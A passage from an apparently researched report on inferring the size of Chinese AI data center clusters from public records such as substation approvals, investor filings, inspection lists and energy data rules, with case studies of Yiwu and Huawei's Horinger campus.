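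The load these transformers can carry depends on whether one of them is a spare. At a power factor of 0.95, which is reasonable for a modern site:

- both transformers running: 2 × 40 MVA × 0.95 = 76 MW
- one able to carry the whole site alone: 1 × 40 MVA × 0.95 = 38 MW

An outsider can't tell which result applies without knowing what the company does at the site. A data center normally needs to keep running if one transformer fails, so its load would be at most 38 MW, or about 32 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2. A factory might accept a partial shutdown if one failed, and so load both more heavily.

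The project's title suggests a factory, but the applicant's name suggests computing. The project is the first phase of an "energy storage smart manufacturing and digitalization" project and carries the brand of 易事特 (East), which makes power supplies and storage equipment. "Digitalization" could mean a server hall next to the factory or just software for the production line. The approval mentions neither servers nor production lines, and 26 circuits averaging 3 MW each could supply either.

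In Nantong the data bureau handles environmental approvals. This one is number 113 in its series for the year, so the bureau evidently does this work routinely, and its role here is not another clue. An outsider who searched only the environmental authority's website could miss the document.

The project filing and the energy-saving review should describe what the site contains, and the review would also give its expected electricity use. Jiangsu's draft rules require a company to pass the review before construction. Until one of these records is found, the Qidong site should be classed as an unexplained load of 38 to 76 MW rather than a data center.

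The site may also grow. The transformers in this phase are numbered 2 and 3, which suggests that the designers left room for a number 1. A third transformer of the same size could raise the substation's capacity to 114 MW with all three running, or 76 MW with one out of service. The approval lapses unless the company starts building within five years, so an outsider may have to wait years to learn whether the project is real.

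Each incoming line is named after the station at its other end, Hongyanggang or Hexing. The new cables are only 0.4 and 0.5 kilometers long, so they probably join existing lines nearby. An outsider can use the station names to look for related work by the grid company. If either station were getting larger transformers at the same time, that would suggest the planners expected the new load soon.

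#### From 110 to 220 kilovolts

The Qidong substation is much too small to supply the 300 MW cluster. The two reports from Datong are the comparable documents. Both cover 220-kilovolt substations, and the project names make their purpose clear. At the Taihang computing center, the two 150 MVA transformers in use can carry 285 MW at a power factor of 0.95, or 270 MW at the required minimum of 0.90.

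But a cluster could use several smaller substations instead of one large one. Four like the one in Qidong could carry 304 MW with every transformer running, or eight could do so with one transformer in each kept as a spare. If the developer applied for them in stages under different company names, an outsider would see several approvals that each seemed to be for an ordinary factory. The addresses would reveal the connection, because the substations would have to be close together, so it makes sense to map every private substation in a county before deciding that none is big enough.

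### Green direct connections

A cluster with its own wind or solar plant leaves a second set of records, because the plant needs approvals too. The NDRC and the NEA set the main rules for green direct connections in a May 2025 notice. The developer draws up one plan covering the power plant, the customer, the line and the link to the public grid, and provincial energy authorities oversee the project. The customer must use at least 60% of the plant's available output, and that power must cover at least 30% of the customer's consumption.

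The authorities need the customer's load to check either ratio, so each application must include it. An outsider could read the size of the site directly from a published list that gave this load beside the plant's capacity. News coverage often gives only the plant's capacity, as it did for a project in Zhongwei, one of the ten data center cluster zones.

On 2 May 2026 a 500 MW solar plant began supplying data centers in Zhongwei directly. The brokerage Kaiyuan Securities, cited by the news site Huanqiu, calls it China's first large project of its kind. The panels can produce 500 MW in strong sunshine. Solar plants in this part of China typically generate the equivalent of about 1,600 hours of full-power output a year, so this one would generate 0.8 TWh a year, or an average of 91 MW.

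If the project meets the two ratios in the notice, they limit how large the load can be:

- the data centers use at least 60% of the output, so they consume at least 0.48 TWh a year, an average of 55 MW
- even if they use all of the output, it covers at least 30% of their consumption, so they consume at most 2.67 TWh, an average of about 300 MW

The lower limit is realistic only if the plant has a lot of storage. The plant produces several hundred megawatts at midday and nothing at night, so a steady load of 55 MW can't use most of its power. With no storage and a typical daily curve of about eleven hours of sun, the load would have to be around 140 MW to use 60% of the output. The best estimate from the published figure is therefore 140 to 300 MW, or less if there are large batteries.

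We can check the method against the Zhongjin base in Ulanqab, because the base's planned electricity consumption and the supply from its wind and solar station are both public. The station supplies about 0.84 TWh a year. If that is its whole output, the ratios imply that the base consumes between 0.5 and 2.8 TWh a year. The design figure of 2.1 TWh falls inside this range, but the range is too wide to be much use by itself.

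The Zhongwei load also belongs to several companies. Huanqiu reports that six of China's ten leading computing companies had moved into the park by the end of April 2026. An outsider can't tell from the solar plant's size whether the total includes one cluster of nearly 300 MW or a dozen smaller data centers.

This problem is likely to become more common. Pan and Baptista reported for Reuters that the energy plan for 2026–2030 encourages industrial parks and local grids to share direct connections among several users. The applicant could then be a park management company, with the cluster as one customer behind the company's meter.

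Many clusters will have no direct connection. The People's Daily lists green power trading, transfers between provinces and combined power-and-load projects as other ways data centers are meeting the 80% target, so an outsider can infer very little from the absence of a direct connection. When one exists, it is useful evidence, partly because a line of 110 kilovolts or more needs an environmental report showing where it ends.

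### Completion records

Completion records show what a company built after it received approval. The Qidong company must carry out an environmental acceptance check before it operates its substation, publish the results and report them to the local environmental authority. The environment ministry's 2017 interim measures require a company to keep its acceptance report public for at least 20 working days and then enter the main details on a national website.

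An outsider could learn from a substation's acceptance report how many transformers the company had installed. If Qidong's report listed one transformer instead of two, the possible load would fall from 76 MW to 38 MW. The date is just as useful because it shows when the site could start drawing large amounts of power.

The acceptance report is easier to miss than the approval, though, because the company publishes it and can do so on its own website or a consultant's. It also does not show how much power the site uses. In Shaoguan, the transformers could carry nearly twelve times the peak load, and a complete set of acceptance reports would have shown only that the substations were ready.

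Guizhou has a similar check on energy use. Its rules make the energy-saving review a basis for accepting the finished project and supervising its operation, so someone has to compare the completed data center with the one the reviewers approved. If Guizhou published the result for each project, an outsider could see whether a site in Gui'an had been built at its full planned size or only in part.

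### Inspection lists

Outsiders can use inspectors' lists to find sites whose earlier records have disappeared. On 11 August 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization published the names of companies due for energy inspections that year, with two lists of computing facilities. One lists 17 facilities chosen for closer inspection, and the other lists 94 facilities with more than 800 standard racks, which must report on their compliance with energy limits. No facility seems to be on both lists, so together they identify 111.

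At 2.5 kW per rack, 800 racks come to 2 MW of IT power. The 300 MW cluster, with 250 MW of IT power, is 125 times that size and would easily qualify. But the list doesn't give rack counts or power for any facility, so a reader couldn't use it to distinguish the cluster from a site a hundredth of its size.

Each entry names the operating company and the facility, and often the specific building. The longer list includes buildings 1 and 3 of the AI computing center belonging to SenseTime, an AI company. Tencent's AI computing center appears as D5D6 on the longer list and D7D8 on the shorter one, and Alibaba's Fengjing site is also split between the two lists. A cluster of ten buildings could take up ten lines, and an outsider who read only one list could miss half of the cluster.

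The company names may be the most valuable part of the two Shanghai lists. At least nine of the listed companies run facilities identified with GDS, a large data center operator, but only two have its Chinese name, 万国, in their names. Searching project filings for 万国 would miss the other seven, which an outsider with the lists can look up by their registered names.

The lists also help rule out other explanations for a large load. The same document names steelworks, chemical plants and chip factories, including SMIC's and TSMC's. If an outsider found an unexplained 220-kilovolt substation next to one of these sites, that site would be the first explanation to consider.

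The commission's 2025 notice used the same threshold of 800 racks, so an outsider can compare the two years' lists and look up any new names. This method is slow because facilities on the 2026 list had to report on their energy use in 2025. A cluster that started up in January 2026 might not appear until August 2027, nineteen months later.

Shanghai is an unlikely place for a new 300 MW cluster, since national policy steers such sites west. But Shanghai drew up its list under a national order from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so authorities in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia should be drawing up similar ones. If they publish those lists with company names, the lists would be among the first documents for an outsider to read.

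Shanghai lists the operating facilities it inspects, while Beijing lists projects it checks to see whether they obtained and followed their energy-saving reviews. A project could therefore appear on a list like Beijing's before it used any power. But Beijing chooses projects at random, so a new cluster might not appear for years.

### What companies tell investors

When a listed company buys a data center business in a major restructuring, the stock exchange can require hundreds of pages about that business, far more than the few lines developers give local authorities. A major restructuring is generally a deal worth at least half of the buyer's assets, revenue or net assets. A disclosure standard that the securities regulator revised in 2025 sets out what the buyer must publish. The exchange then sends questions, and the replies stay on its website, whereas an environmental report may be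 gone in a week.

Western Securities' reply about Yixin runs to more than 460 pages, including 77 on the company's business and technology and 55 on its customers and revenue. The buyer, Hunan Huasheng, is a textile maker that wants a second line of business, so an outsider who followed only technology companies would have had no reason to read its filings.

Some of the figures help show whether a project is progressing. Yixin began building a computing center in Zixing, in Hunan province, in August 2022. By June 2025 it had spent 76.6 million yuan of an expected 177 million, or 43% in almost three years. The project filing for Zixing would not have shown that construction was behind schedule. The exchange also pointed out that Huasheng had 115 million yuan in cash and Yixin 27 million, while Yixin's centers in Zixing and Haikou both still needed a lot of money.

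The reply also gives the share of Yixin's racks in use, which rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in the first half of 2025. Multiplying this share by the number of racks, the power per rack and the PUE gives a rough load for the whole company. This is an upper estimate, because a customer may rent a rack and leave its servers idle. The company puts the PUE of its Shenzhen center at 1.21, but that was measured in 2017.

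#### Reading power from a rental contract

Contracts can also reveal a data center's size, though less obviously. In June 2026, 中国证券报 (2026), the China Securities Journal, printed a listed company's explanation of its results at the Zhongenyun data center in Fangshan, Beijing. An internet company rents the whole center under a contract that runs from January 2021 to the end of 2030. The tenant pays 271.70 yuan per ampere per month before tax, a price fixed for the first eight years.

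An ampere is a unit of current, and current multiplied by voltage gives power. At 220 volts, the usual voltage for equipment in China, each ampere is worth 0.22 kW. The rent for one ampere is 3,260 yuan a year. So for every 100 million yuan of annual rent at this price:

- 100 million yuan ÷ 3,260 yuan = about 30,700 amperes
- 30,700 amperes × 0.22 kW = about 6.7 MW of IT power

At the same price, the cluster's 250 MW of IT power would bring in about 3.7 billion yuan a year. An outsider could therefore look for data center companies whose rental income had jumped by billions of yuan. The conversion depends on the voltage, and some large operators supply servers with direct current at 240 volts, which would make the power 9% higher. Prices also vary with the location and the age of the contract, and the price per ampere would probably be lower in Inner Mongolia than in Beijing.

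The company also told investors that its spending on electricity and water in 2025 had risen in line with revenue. An electricity bill is a more direct measure of power use than rent, because it reflects the electricity used by both the servers and the cooling. At an assumed price of 0.6 yuan per kWh, 100 million yuan would pay for 167 million kWh, or an average of 19 MW of facility power. If an outsider knew both the rent and the bill, the difference between the two power estimates would show how heavily the tenant was using its machines.

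The company calls the tenant only "internet customer A". It says the customer took the center in 2021, early in construction, and then installed its servers in stages. It adds that finding a customer for a large wholesale data center commonly takes more than one or two years. These details fit any of several Chinese internet companies. This explanation appeared more than five years after the contract, so the contract is good evidence of the site's size but gave outsiders no early warning of it.

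#### Names from a takeover

The accounts of the company set up to buy Chindata list the companies behind Chindata's sites, but their description of the deal gives no power figures. The audit firm Pan-China reported on these accounts in June 2026. The purchase closed on 16 January 2026 for 28 billion yuan. The listed arm of HEC, Chindata's partner in the "multi-gigawatt" projects, plans to take full ownership.

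The buyer acquired eight companies, including 大同秦数信息技术有限公司 in Datong, 张家口思达柯数据有限公司 in Zhangjiakou and 南通思达歌数据科技有限公司 in Nantong. None of the eight names contains 秦淮数据, Chindata's Chinese brand. As with GDS in Shanghai, an outsider who searched Datong's environmental reports for the brand could miss the substation if it is listed under the local company's name.

The auditors also treat a construction project as important if its total investment exceeds 0.3% of the group's assets. The goodwill, fixed assets and intangible assets valued in the report add up to nearly 30 billion yuan, so the threshold is at least about 90 million. A new 250 MW cluster would easily pass it, costing 1.3 billion yuan even at the 5,300 yuan per kilowatt implied by Qingyang's early budgets, which was far too low. Accounts of this kind normally show the budget and progress of each important project, so they are one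 of the few company records that can reveal a site to an outsider before it opens.

The takeover price is less helpful because the 28 billion yuan covered the whole business, including its contracts and expected growth, and over 16 billion of it is goodwill. Dividing the price by a cost per megawatt would therefore greatly overstate how much capacity Chindata has built.

#### Where energy quotas come up

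Stock exchanges ask about approvals because a buyer could lose money on a site that isn't allowed to operate. In June 2026, China International Capital Corporation, an investment bank, replied to the Shenzhen exchange's questions about an acquisition by Runze, a large data center operator. The second question is about whether the target's assets comply with the law, and the third is about a valuation based on future income.

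An outsider should look for an energy quota in these parts. A missing energy-saving review can force a company to remove a site from a deal, as in the Nansha case, so the seller has a strong reason to produce the review for every remaining site. An income-based valuation needs forecasts of rented capacity and electricity costs for years ahead. If the bank breaks these down by site, an outsider can compare the forecast consumption with the level the reviewers approved.

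These disclosures depend on a sale or a stock market listing. A private company like ByteDance or a government ministry can build a cluster without explaining it to investors. If it rents the building instead, the landlord may have to disclose the contract, but would probably identify the tenant only by a label like "customer A".

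## What stays closed, and the rules that keep it closed

Even a private company that avoids investors or a ministry that avoids publicity must tell the grid company how much power it wants, where and when, before it can draw 300 MW from the public grid. The table lists the closed records that result.

| Closed record | What it would show about the 300 MW cluster | Likely reason it is closed |
|---|---|---|
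| Connection application | Requested size and date, address, equipment | The customer's commercial secrets |
| Supply plan | Voltage, feeding substations, backup | The customer's commercial secrets |
| Load forecasts by substation | How much of the request planners believe, and for which year | No duty to release them; large sets may count as "important data" |
| Network maps and power-flow models | Which lines can carry the load | Probably "important data"; parts may be state secrets |
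| Metered load | Real consumption, hour by hour | Market rules limit it to members who need it |
| Dispatch data | Live flows and switching | Security rules confine it to protected systems |

The suppliers' disclosure rules cover the first two records, and the electricity market rules cover metered load. The entries for forecasts and network models are inferences from general definitions in the energy sector's data rules.

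### What the records would add

An outsider would learn the most, with the least effort, from the connection application. Its equipment list should show whether the site is a data center or a smelter, though the requested capacity may be well above what the site will use.

Power plants' connections to the grid are more closely regulated than customers' connections. Xinhua reported in December 2026 that, under revised rules taking effect on 1 January 2027, grid companies must handle plants' connections on an online platform that shows progress at each stage. Regulators will be able to penalize eight kinds of violation. The reported changes concern generators and links between grids, so they would not produce a list of large customers waiting to connect. At most, a wind or solar plant built for a cluster might go through the platform.

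A load forecast would show how much of the requested capacity the planners expect a developer to use. If a developer asked for 300 MW and the forecast for its substation rose by only 90 MW, the planners would be expecting it to use about 30%, as data centers in the north-west do. But a forecast can miss a cluster if the developer approaches the grid company late.

A power-flow model is a computer model of the network's lines, transformers, generators and loads. Engineers use it to calculate how much power each line will carry. At every point in the network, the power coming in has to equal the power going out, so someone with the model and the measured flows can work out a load without seeing the customer's meter. Suppose two lines bring 210 and 130 MW into a substation with no generator, and a third carries 40 MW away. The substation's customers are using 300 MW, less a small amount lost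 as heat.

Members of the electricity market can already see average flows on important lines. They could add up the flows into a substation only if every line into it is published, and a cluster's own 220-kilovolt line may well not be on the list.

Unlike the other records, hourly meter readings would show whether the site started at full size or in steps of perhaps 50 MW, and whether it was still running a year later. They would also give an actual load factor to replace the 70% assumed in these calculations. But they would not identify the user if a landlord held the account.

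### What counts as a state secret

China revised its State Secrets Law in 2024, effective 1 May. The law has three levels of secrecy, and unless other rules apply, protection lasts at most 30 years for 绝密 (top secret), 20 for 机密 (highly secret) and 10 for 秘密 (secret).

Officials use lists for each sector to decide what belongs at each secrecy level. According to the secrecy administration's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the classification rules in force since May 2025, each list has a catalog that gives every secret item's name and level, how long it stays secret, who may know it and which level of government produces it. The Central Military Commission writes the lists for military matters. Under the rules, officials should also classify precisely and as little as possible.

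Many of these catalogs are not public. An outsider who has not seen the power sector catalog cannot tell whether a provincial load forecast is a state secret or just an internal document.

The rules distinguish original classification, where an official applies the list, from derived classification, where someone produces a secret while working on a matter that is already classified. Whether a connection application is secret therefore depends on the customer. If a ministry's cluster is a state secret, the grid company would probably have to treat its application, supply plan and meter readings as secret too, while an application of the same size from an internet company would be an ordinary business record.

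The 2024 law also gives officials grounds to withhold "work secrets" (工作秘密), which are not state secrets but matters that arise in official duties and would do some harm if leaked. A county's notes on which data centers it expects could easily qualify, so a refusal to release a document doesn't prove that the site is military.

### The energy sector's data rules

For an ordinary commercial cluster, the more relevant rules are the data security measures for the energy industry that the NEA issued on 8 December 2025. They apply for five years from 1 July 2026, according to *China Releases Trial Measures on Data Security Management in the Energy Sector*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards project in China. The newspaper China Energy News (中国能源报, 2025) reported that an NEA official called them the first document to apply the 2021 Data Security Law to the energy industry.

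GMT8 Press' *National Energy Administration* (2025) provides an unofficial translation of the measures. They cover data from planning, design, construction, transport and consumption, among other activities, which includes all six closed records. But they apply to organizations in the energy industry, and a data center developer is probably not one. The measures could therefore cover a load figure in the grid company's database but not the same figure in the developer's prospectus.

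The measures sort data into three levels:

- **Core data** has high coverage and precision or large scale, and its misuse could directly affect political security.
- **Important data** could directly harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaked or someone tampered with it.
- **General data** is everything else.

Data that affects only one organization does not normally count as important data, so a single company's connection application is most likely general data. That does not make it public, because the grid company still has to protect its customer's secrets. A file of all the large applications in Inner Mongolia is more likely to count as important data, since coverage and precision can raise the level. Data that becomes a state secret when combined falls under the secrecy law instead.

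The list an outsider would most want, showing every large customer and its requested load, probably has stronger legal protection than any single entry in it. Cui Runxing, who works on digital systems at a subsidiary of Shandong Energy, gave 中国能源报 the industry's reason, which is that energy data becomes much more sensitive once someone has collected, linked and analyzed it in depth.

On 30 June 2026 the NEA released a guide for sorting energy data into these levels, according to Trivium China's *State releases new data classifications for energy industry* (2026). *Hydrogen Energy Incorporated into Primary Energy Data Classification* (2026), an analysis by the metals data company SMM, gives detailed rules from the guide, but only for hydrogen. It lists the locations of hydrogen plants, filling stations and pipelines as important data if the coordinates are accurate to 100 meters or better,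 and real-time control instructions for hydrogen production as core data.

The guide may treat power facilities differently. But if its 100-meter limit also applied to substations, it would affect environmental reports, one of the best published sources on clusters. Coordinates given to the nearest second of latitude locate a substation to within about 30 meters, which is more precise than the limit would allow. The reports might then give only a street address, or have their coordinates removed before publication, as happened with one of the Datong reports.

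#### Who can see the data

Grid companies have to encrypt important data, limit access by job and keep logs. When they give such data to someone else, they must keep a record of the transfer for at least three years, which would help investigators trace a leak. Contractors who build or run the information systems may not use the data for anything else. Restrictions like these may reinforce grid engineers' habit of testing their methods on standard model networks, although the habit is older than these measures.

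Sending important data abroad requires an official security assessment, so a grid company could not give a province's load data to a foreign university or an international inspector without one.

The regulator doesn't automatically receive the data either. Companies send the provincial energy authority a directory of their important data, with its type, scale, precision and use, and the province passes a reviewed version to the NEA. According to GMT8 Press' translation, the directory leaves out the data itself. The NEA could learn from the directory alone that a company holds detailed load data for a province, but not the loads themselves.

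Provincial authorities and the large state energy companies are also supposed to improve their monitoring of risks that arise when people collect and link energy data from public channels. An outsider looking for a cluster does this by matching a project code to a substation and a company's accounts, even if they have never seen a closed record. The provision does not make such work illegal, but officials who noticed a revealing combination could respond by publishing less.

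#### Protected control systems

Dispatch data has extra protection because an attacker could use the systems that hold it to cause a blackout. The NEA's measures on cybersecurity in the power industry, *电力行业网络安全管理办法*, make energy regulators responsible for deciding which of the industry's systems are critical infrastructure. Networks that carry state secrets come under separate rules.

The NDRC's rules for power monitoring systems, *电力监控系统安全防护规定* (2024), divide those systems into production control and management information. Software that monitors power equipment in real time belongs in zone I, the most protected. Software that works closely with it goes in zone II, and software for analysis and operating decisions goes in zone III. The production control systems run on dedicated networks, and barriers separate them from the management information side.

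These rules protect the systems but do not make every number in them secret. Xinhua published the peak load of Shaoguan's computing zone, which was presumably measured in such a system. A grid company can release a peak-load figure without giving anyone access to its controls.

### How a secret project stays out of the published record

An ordinary 300 MW cluster leaves a project filing, an energy-saving review and an environmental report. Chinese law provides an exemption or a special procedure for secret projects at each step.

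The State Council's regulations on project filing require developers to use the national online platform, except for projects involving state secrets. A secret project can therefore go through the process without an online entry or a project code that an outsider could search for.

The NDRC's 2023 rules on energy-saving reviews exempted projects involving state secrets from preparing a separate energy report. Reviewers didn't issue a separate opinion on these projects either, so the document that would normally give a site's expected energy consumption may not exist. The 2025 measures replaced these rules, but the government had no obvious reason to drop the exemption.

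The Environmental Impact Assessment Law requires public consultation on projects with major environmental effects, unless the state requires secrecy. It leaves the Central Military Commission to set the procedure for military facilities. For civilian projects, the environment ministry's 2013 disclosure guide lets developers remove state and commercial secrets from the public version of a report if they explain the deletions to the authority. An outsider may therefore find an incomplete report for a sensitive civilian site and no report for a military one.

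A company cannot use the secrecy exemption just because it wants privacy. Someone with the authority to classify information has to find a basis for secrecy in the lists. ByteDance could ask to delete its equipment details as commercial secrets, but the deletion would not normally cover the existence of its substation.

Secrecy is also harder further up the grid. A 300 MW load may require larger transformers at a public substation that supplies a whole district, and the grid company would have trouble treating that substation as secret. An outsider might then find an expansion that no visible customer explains. That is a weak clue, because grid companies may also build ahead of demand, as happened in Shaoguan.

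Gaps in document numbers might provide another clue. The Qidong approval was number 113 in its series for the year, so an outsider could look for numbers that never appear online. Most gaps probably have routine explanations, such as a late upload or a number assigned to a different kind of document. A secret project also might not use the ordinary series.

### Records that are public but hard to reach

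Some records are public in China but unavailable abroad. In April 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended foreign institutions' access to several collections, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Readers at Chinese universities could still open them. The yearbooks contain electricity figures, and theses from power engineering schools sometimes study a real local grid.

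Foreign users also lost some access to company data at about the same time. Press reports in 2023 described limits on overseas use of Wind, a financial data service, and of the company search sites Qichacha and Tianyancha. Without them, it is harder to trace a local company such as 大同秦数信息技术有限公司 back to Chindata.

Many local government websites load slowly or not at all from foreign IP addresses, and it is hard to tell whether a site is blocking foreigners or is just badly maintained. An outsider should record a failed connection as "not checked" and try again from an address in China, because treating it as an empty search result would make a region look as if it had no projects. Some permits may also be missing from the web. Epoch AI warns in the *Methodology* for its worldwide data center research that permits may not be online in every jurisdiction.

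Officials sometimes remove documents after foreigners draw attention to them. Local governments in Xinjiang took down construction tenders and other papers after researchers and journalists used them to document the region's internment camps. A computing cluster is far less sensitive, but it still makes sense to save a copy of any useful record before writing about it. Outsiders who are in China also have to consider the Counter-Espionage Law, whose 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage to include obtaining documents and data related to national security and interests.

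#### The masked dataset

Concern about losing sources has already affected research on Chinese computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 systems worldwide, but the public version replaces the names of the Chinese systems and rounds their figures to protect sources.

Readers can still use the masked data to compare China with other countries or follow growth over time. They cannot use an entry for a large system to look for its substation, or check whether two entries describe the same site. The masking therefore removes the part of the dataset most useful to an outsider trying to find a particular cluster.

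Masking is not universal. Epoch AI, which worked on the same dataset, now publishes pages on named Chinese campuses such as Huawei's in Hohhot. This newer work relies heavily on satellite images, and Chinese officials cannot take an American company's images offline. That may be why Epoch AI can be more open about these sites, although many of them were already in the news.

Less is public about who owns the chips in China. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Another 1.12 million are listed only under China. At the rates used above, the 300 MW cluster might hold the equivalent of 119,000 to 250,000 H100s. If the 1.12 million chips were H100-class, the cluster could account for 11 to 22% of them, and no one could tell from the count who owned it.

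### The search for cryptocurrency mines

In 2021 the Chinese state used its closed records to look for computing that people were trying to hide. The central government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May, and in September the NDRC and other bodies ordered local authorities to phase it out and to monitor abnormal electricity use. They also barred mining under the name of a data center.

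To find cryptocurrency mines, grid companies could look for customers whose steady power use did not match their declared business, such as a warehouse that used as much power at 3 a.m. as at noon, and send inspectors. Telecom regulators looked for internet connections to mining pools, the services through which miners combine their work, and Inner Mongolia set up a hotline for reports from the public.

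The authorities found both large and small operations. Inner Mongolia reported closing 45 mining projects and put the saving at about 6.6 TWh of electricity a year, which is an average of about 750 MW in total, or 17 MW per project. Jiangsu's telecom regulator found about 4,500 internet addresses taking part in mining, which together used around 260,000 kWh a day. That is an average of 11 MW across the province, or 2.4 kW per address, about as much as a single mining machine uses.

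Even so, a lot of mining seems to have continued. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks where Bitcoin is mined, put China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at zero in July 2021, about 22% two months later, and 21% in January 2022. Bitcoin mining used more than 10 GW worldwide at the time, so a fifth of it would have used at least 2 GW, about as much as seven 300 MW clusters.

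These estimates depend on the internet addresses that mining pools record, and miners can disguise their addresses. The drop to zero was probably exaggerated, because miners in China had a strong motive to appear to be elsewhere that summer. Four years later, in November 2025, Reuters reported an industry estimate that put China's share of mining at 14%, and linked the revival to cheap electricity and surplus data center capacity in some regions.

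The hidden cryptocurrency mines are weak evidence that a 300 MW AI cluster could easily escape the grid company's notice. Miners can divide their machines among many buildings because the machines hardly need to communicate. Some told CNBC in late 2021 that they had done so and were buying power from small hydropower stations off the main grid. A site of 2 or 3 MW looks much like a small factory. A large AI cluster needs fast links between its chips, and splitting it into a hundred such sites would make it much less useful for training a large model.

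The grid company also would not need to search its meter data to find a 300 MW cluster that it had connected itself. It could still be wrong about the customer's business, as with the mines that posed as data centers, and would need an inspection or other evidence to find out what the computers were doing.

The mining case is another reason to doubt that information reaches the central government. Local officials may have left some of the 2 GW alone because they wanted the tax revenue or had surplus power to sell. They would have even more to gain from protecting a large AI cluster. The NEA can demand a supplier's files, but it has to know which ones to ask for.

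## What the known cases show

Published records are hard for an outsider to search without a name or a place to start from. The best-known AI sites in China became public in different ways. Reporters found a group of projects in Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang, mainly by reading documents, while Huawei itself announced its campus in Horinger. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg about two gigawatt-scale sites, one each for the AI model developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

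### Yiwu: plans for 115,000 chips

Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, published in July 2025, used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. If the approvals were posted online when they were granted, an outsider could have found the plans six to nine months before Bloomberg's article.

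The documents were unusually clear about purpose, which is normally the hardest thing to establish. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that every company said in its investment plan that it wanted Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Those are AI chips, so a reader didn't have to guess a site's purpose from its electrical load. Some documents also named the tenant. According to The Decoder, the energy company Nyocor planned a first phase of 250 servers, or about 2,000 chips, to lease to Infinigence AI. Tang reports in *Nyocor to Spend USD64 Million on AI Computing Power Center* that Nyocor also planned to spend 451 million yuan on a 5,000 P center in Changji, near Urumqi, so searching for the company's name could lead an outsider to a second site.

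The number of chips also gives a rough estimate of power demand. At about one kilowatt per chip, 115,000 chips need 115 MW of IT power. About 70% of the computing was planned for one government-backed compound near Yiwu, which would need about 80 MW. That is about a third of the 250 MW of IT power in the 300 MW cluster.

Secondhand reports were less clear about the location. RCR Wireless said the compound might be a computing center planned for Urumqi, the regional capital. The Decoder put the compound near Yiwu, several hundred kilometers to the east.

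#### What was there in 2025

Bloomberg confirmed that a data center was under construction on the outskirts of Yiwu. An employee of one of the area's largest investment firms said the company planned to spend about 5 billion yuan on the project in 2025 and 2026, and that DeepSeek was among the AI companies that had shown interest.

By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders to provide computing. Invezz's *China's AI gamble* (2025) describes the seven as having broken ground or signed contracts, so fewer than seven may have been under construction. One operator claimed to be running DeepSeek's latest model on advanced hardware, but Invezz calls the details murky.

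At the time, American export rules barred the sale of the planned chips to China, and the project documents didn't explain how the companies would get them. Two former senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips, 22% of the number in the plans. Bloomberg found no evidence that the companies had obtained the chips or could obtain them. Asia Business Daily reported this but wrote in its headline that China had "secured" the chips, so an outsider who relied on headlines would have recorded a purchase without evidence that it had happened.

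Invezz reported that some analysts thought many of the projects were more about showing support for Beijing's AI goals than about real computing. Local authorities were also offering free electricity quotas and operating subsidies. A developer applying for these benefits has a reason to make its project sound impressive, and it can list more chips in the application without buying them.

Even so, Yiwu is the best evidence that published records can reveal sites that better-connected people have missed. Bloomberg interviewed more than ten people, including American investigators and people familiar with China's black market in chips. They hadn't known about the data centers in Xinjiang.

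#### What has been built since

About ten days after Bloomberg's article, the cooling equipment supplier 英维克 (2025) gave the first solid figures for a working site. In *英维克高能效数据中心冷却方案落地新疆天山北麓*, it announced that the second phase of Yiwu county's advanced computing cluster was running, with 250 high-density racks and 7,000 P of computing. At one P per H100, this is equivalent to about 7,000 of the 115,000 planned chips, or 6%.

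At the conversion rates used for Hohhot, 7,000 P would need between 7 and 15 MW of IT power. Under the standard-rack convention of 2.5 kW per rack, the site's 250 racks would need only 0.6 MW. An outsider who used that convention would underestimate the site's IT power at least elevenfold.

The supplier wanted to advertise its equipment and didn't name the chips. It is also unclear whether this cluster is inside the compound Bloomberg described.

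By May 2026 a cluster was operating in Hami, the city that administers Yiwu. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) describes hundreds of servers in a 200-square-meter room there. Paruq Yehya, who heads a local digital development bureau, said three clients were competing for one company's computing power. He also said the equipment had arrived before the skilled staff. Xinhua doesn't say whether the cluster is in Yiwu county, and a room that size could hold only a small part of what was originally planned.

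An outsider tracking the area around Hami needs to check the records of more than one government. The Thirteenth Division of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization that runs its own towns and farms, issues environmental approvals for projects on its land there. One of them, *关于第十三师新星市算力产业园源网荷储一体化项目环境影响报告表的批复* (2025), covers a 50 MW solar plant for a computing industry park. It lists the plant's coordinates, a planned expansion to 100 MW and an 11.2-kilometer line to the park.

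This park is a different site from the Yiwu compound, and the approval shows how a small site can leave a record by accident. The solar plant connects to a 35-kilovolt substation in the park. A substation at that voltage doesn't require an environmental assessment, so on its own it might have left no report. The plant should average about 9 MW if it gets the 1,600 hours of full output a year that are typical of the north-west, which suggests a park of tens of megawatts at most.

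### Huawei's campus in Horinger

Huawei's campus is a better test of how accurately outsiders can measure a site, because Epoch AI has tracked it building by building. The table sorts the evidence in Epoch AI's timeline by type.

| Date | Event | Main evidence | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins in three zones | Official ceremony, satellite images | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | Satellite images | 42 MW |
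| May 2026 | Building 4 running | Satellite images | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | Satellite images | 170 MW |
| September 2026 | Completion filing for Building 2 | Local government announcement | No change |
| December 2026 | Building 2 running (estimate) | Completion filing plus three months | 216 MW |
| February 2028 | Building 6 running (estimate) | Construction times, reported chip capacity | 351 MW |

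The ceremony was an early clue, coming 20 months before the first building started running and 34 months before the campus reached 170 MW. But it didn't show how large the site would become, and the plans are still uncertain. Epoch cites one report that an unconfirmed second phase could expand the campus to as many as 50 buildings.

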